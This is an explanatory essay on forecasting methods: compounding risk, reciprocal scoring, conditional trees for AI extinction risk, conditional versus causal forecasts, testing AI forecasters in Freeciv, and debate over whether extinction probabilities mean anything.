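Etel Solingen suggested that non-specialists relied on a simple theory that countries with dangerous neighbours and enough money will eventually want the bomb. The forecasts partly fit this. Non-specialists gave higher probabilities than specialists to six of the eight countries that the theory would wrongly pick out, including Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. But they also gave an average of 8% to twelve places that the theory doesn't pick out, compared with the specialists' 4%. They may simply have overestimated the chances of unlikely events.

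### Risks that build up over decades

Long-range forecasters must account for how risk accumulates over time. If an event has probability f in each period and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war becomes 63% over a century. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance over five years should give it 36% over ten and 67% over 25, unless they expect the risk to change.

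Most of Tetlock's forecasters who began at 10% or more raised their estimates by less than the formula implies. They may have stuck too closely to their first number, or they may have expected the danger to fade. Tetlock and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because the nuclear specialists, who were more accurate, also followed the formula more closely.

The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war. The nuclear specialists gave it an 11% chance within 25 years and the others 18%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave nearly the same chance of a war within 100 years, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better record doesn't help a reader choose between those forecasts. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have had the worse average score, 0.85 against 0.73.

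As in Sempere's example of a catastrophe with a small chance of happening each year, we can learn little about the size of a risk from a period in which nothing happened. Even if the risk of nuclear war had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of going 25 years without one.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

If an event will resolve too late for forecasts to be scored against the outcome, an organiser can reward people for matching other forecasters. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Someone who expects the other team to work hard and come close to the truth therefore has an incentive to do the same.

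Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using ten questions that resolved in less than four weeks, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first group could win prizes for accuracy, the second for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third by lottery. The groups' median error scores, in standard deviations, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, with lower scores better. People who predicted the superforecasters were therefore about as accurate as people who predicted events, and both groups did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which also counted the ranges people gave, those who predicted events had a small but statistically significant advantage over those who predicted the superforecasters.

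The experiment tested a favourable version of the method. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants were predicting the forecasts of people more skilled than themselves, which gave them a stronger reason to look for the truth than predicting their equals would. In the version meant for real use, the two teams are equally skilled.

Rewarding forecasters for matching each other can go wrong because matching answers earn the prize even if they are bad. Suppose three people must say how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win only if they agree. They could all do weeks of modelling and say 500 million, but they would win just as much if they all did a quick web search and said 100 million, or if they all said zero. Karger and colleagues show that low-effort answers stop earning the prize if everyone knows that at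 least one person always does the work and that others who work hard will reach the same answer.

A shared mistake is harder to prevent. Suppose a forecaster believes 400,000 people will die but expects the other team to say 280,000. If she cares only about the prize for matching the other team, her best answer is 280,000. If she cares equally about being right and winning the prize, and both losses grow with the square of the error, her best answer is halfway between, at 340,000. The proof that people will report what they believe assumes that no one expects the other team to be biased.

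Karger and colleagues also used the method in August 2020, when two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how 13 American policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They thought a national mask mandate would save about 30,000 lives in 2020. Their combined median forecast for deaths that year without any new policy was 280,000, but the actual number was almost 379,000. A forecaster who privately expected 379,000 would probably have earned more by giving a lower number. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs.

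The agreement between the teams shows that their rankings were not random. It doesn't show that they were right, because both teams were reading the same news and the same epidemiological models. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low ranking for banning large gatherings, but cast doubt on the high ranking for a three-week stay-at-home order.

### Finding early signs of a distant event

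Another approach is to look for questions that resolve soon and whose answers would change people's minds about the distant one. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Conditional Trees* with the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI risk, about events that would make them more or less worried, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if it happened. A conditional tree is a diagram of these estimates, with a branch for each way the earlier events could turn out.

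In one tree, seven superforecasters initially put the risk of extinction at 0.94% on average. They then considered two warning signs: experts judge that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be practical to make, and AI systems kill more than a million people without an effective global response. They thought there was a 2.8% chance that both would happen, in which case they would raise their estimate of extinction risk to 6.2%.

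The branch with both warning signs contributes 0.028 × 6.2%, or about 0.17 percentage points, to the total risk of 0.94%. The remaining 0.77 points come from the other 97.2% of cases, where the risk averages 0.79%. Finding out whether both signs occur would therefore have a 2.8% chance of raising the estimate by 5.3 points, and would otherwise lower it by 0.15 points. The average size of the change is about 0.3 points. The most useful questions have a reasonably likely answer that would change the estimate a lot.

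McCaslin and colleagues measured how much of the uncertainty about extinction the answer to each question would remove on average. Among questions resolving by 2030, the researchers' own were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. But the eight superforecasters who made this comparison had also helped to pick the best of the 75 questions, while the researchers had chosen the website questions for their popularity. Even the answer to the best question for 2030 would remove only 3.6% of the uncertainty, and one person's response accounted for most of that.

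The method also assumes that people know how they would change their minds, and the biosecurity surveys gave some reason to doubt this. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in early 2024, because two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that news, or thinking through the scenarios, might explain the change. It was larger than the update most of the questions would have produced.

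### An election and a recession

A tree shows how one event changes the probability of another, but not whether it causes it. Suppose an opposition party is more likely to win an election when the economy is already weak, and the winner has no effect on the economy at all:

| Economy before the election | Chance of this | Opposition's chance of winning | Chance of a recession next year, whoever wins |
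|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Strong | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The opposition wins in 46% of cases (28% with a weak economy and 18% with a strong one). A recession follows in half of the weak-economy cases and a tenth of the strong-economy ones, so the chance of a recession if the opposition wins is (14% + 1.8%) ÷ 46%, or 34%. If the government wins, the same calculation gives 19%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a voter who took the 15-point gap as a reason to support the government would be mistaken.

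A conditional market would produce the same two numbers. One contract pays $1 if the opposition wins and a recession follows, pays nothing if it wins and no recession follows, and returns the stake if it loses. If traders were well informed, this contract would trade at about 34 cents and the matching contract on a government win at about 19 cents. A bank could use these prices to prepare for either result, but they would measure the effect of the election only if something unrelated to the economy, such as a coin toss, decided the winner.

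Alexander notes that exchanges have been slow to offer conditional contracts, partly because traders get refunds if the condition isn't met and partly because sports betting attracts more customers. Unlikely conditions are a particular problem because traders will probably get their money back, as with contracts on replications that may never be run.

One way to get closer to the causal question is to compare cases in which the other relevant factors are the same. In the example, the chance of a recession with a weak economy is 50% whoever wins, so the gap disappears once the forecaster holds the economy fixed. Real elections involve many more factors, and ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast. Alexander suggests that an AI system could forecast them all fairly cheaply. The system would still have to include whatever affects both the vote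 and the economy, and leave out anything that the new government changes. If the winner's tax plan caused a recession by discouraging investment, comparing only cases with equal investment would hide the effect.

The other way is to ask directly about a policy's effect. Forecasters who expect mask mandates mainly in severe outbreaks may predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they think masks save lives. Karger and colleagues therefore told their teams to imagine each policy starting at once with everything else unchanged, so that its adoption would not be a sign of a severe outbreak. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the organisers had to rely on reciprocal scoring, despite its risk of shared mistakes.

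Poast thinks good predictions in world politics are usually conditional. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer forecast that Europe would become unstable again if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, and Poast considers the forecast quite accurate. That is too generous, because the condition was never met and the forecast therefore can't be scored as right or wrong.

### AI systems and a replayable world

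Several AI forecasting companies, including FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, now offer conditional forecasts. Alexander, who talked to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the conditional ones. The people he spoke to expect gradual improvement. They thought current systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not say whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person. The Institute is preparing a new test and expects results in a few months.

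Testing causal forecasts is harder, since nobody can rerun an election. The Institute's solution is to use *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which players build up rival countries over thousands of simulated years. Researchers can save a game and play on from that point many times, then do the same with only one thing changed. If a country wins 400 of 1,000 games after making an alliance and 300 of 1,000 without it, the alliance adds about 10 percentage points to its chance of winning, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Researchers can then compare this result with an AI system's forecast of the effect.

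The game also shows how likely each outcome was, which real history can't do. Tetlock and colleagues had recommended simulations for this reason. A game can show whether an AI system mistakes a conditional relationship for a causal one. It is much less informative about how well the system would judge a real tax cut, because *Freeciv* has fixed rules and a complete record of events. A system that failed in the game would probably fail in the real world too, but one that succeeded might still fail there.

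### Whether an extinction probability means anything

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy because they have none of the usual bases for a trustworthy probability.

Questions about whether AI will cause human extinction have no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, to supply a base rate. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of thousands of similar drivers. AI has never caused human extinction, and possible comparisons, such as earlier technologies or species that humans wiped out, give very different answers.

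Forecasters have no accepted theory of how an AI system would come to kill everyone. Engineers can estimate the risk of a dam failing from the strength of its materials and the pressure of the water, but nobody has a comparable model for AI, with parts that researchers can measure separately.

The estimates then depend on the forecasters' judgment, and no track record shows that they can judge risks of this kind. Forecasters who score well on elections and wars may still be unable to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Even a hundred questions might not be enough to test this, because if a hundred independent events each had a 1% chance, there would be a 37% chance that none happened.

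Defenders reply that people rely on probabilities even when they don't state them. Anyone who makes a decision, in de Neufville's words, is "implicitly forecasting what's likely to happen". Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, and a $1 billion safeguard would reduce the risk of it by a tenth. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk without it is above 0.1%. A government that understands these figures and declines to buy it is acting as if the risk were lower. Stating the probability at least allows other people to dispute it.

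This reply is right about decisions, but it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. Uncertainty matters to a decision only if it covers the point at which the decision would change. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement about AI put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.12% and 20%. If estimates for the $10 trillion disaster had the same range, both groups should buy the $1 billion safeguard. If the safeguard cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 10%, and the groups would disagree. Rough estimates are therefore useful for cheap precautions, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger for expensive ones, because the decision depends on which group is right and there is no good way to find out.

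### From a probability to a decision

Even an accurate probability may not help someone decide what to do. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of officials who learn that Iran has a 30% chance of openly becoming a nuclear power within a year. They would find it far more useful to know how that probability would change if the United States eased sanctions, or if it tightened them and threatened an attack. They would also need to know how likely each policy was to start a war. De Neufville similarly criticises forecasting as usually practised, because decision-makers also need to know why something might happen and what would make it more or less likely.

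De Neufville hopes AI systems will be fast enough to make working through every option practical. But this would require conditional and causal forecasts, and AI systems did badly in the one reported test on conditional questions. Officials who used such forecasts now would be relying on the systems' record with a different kind of question.
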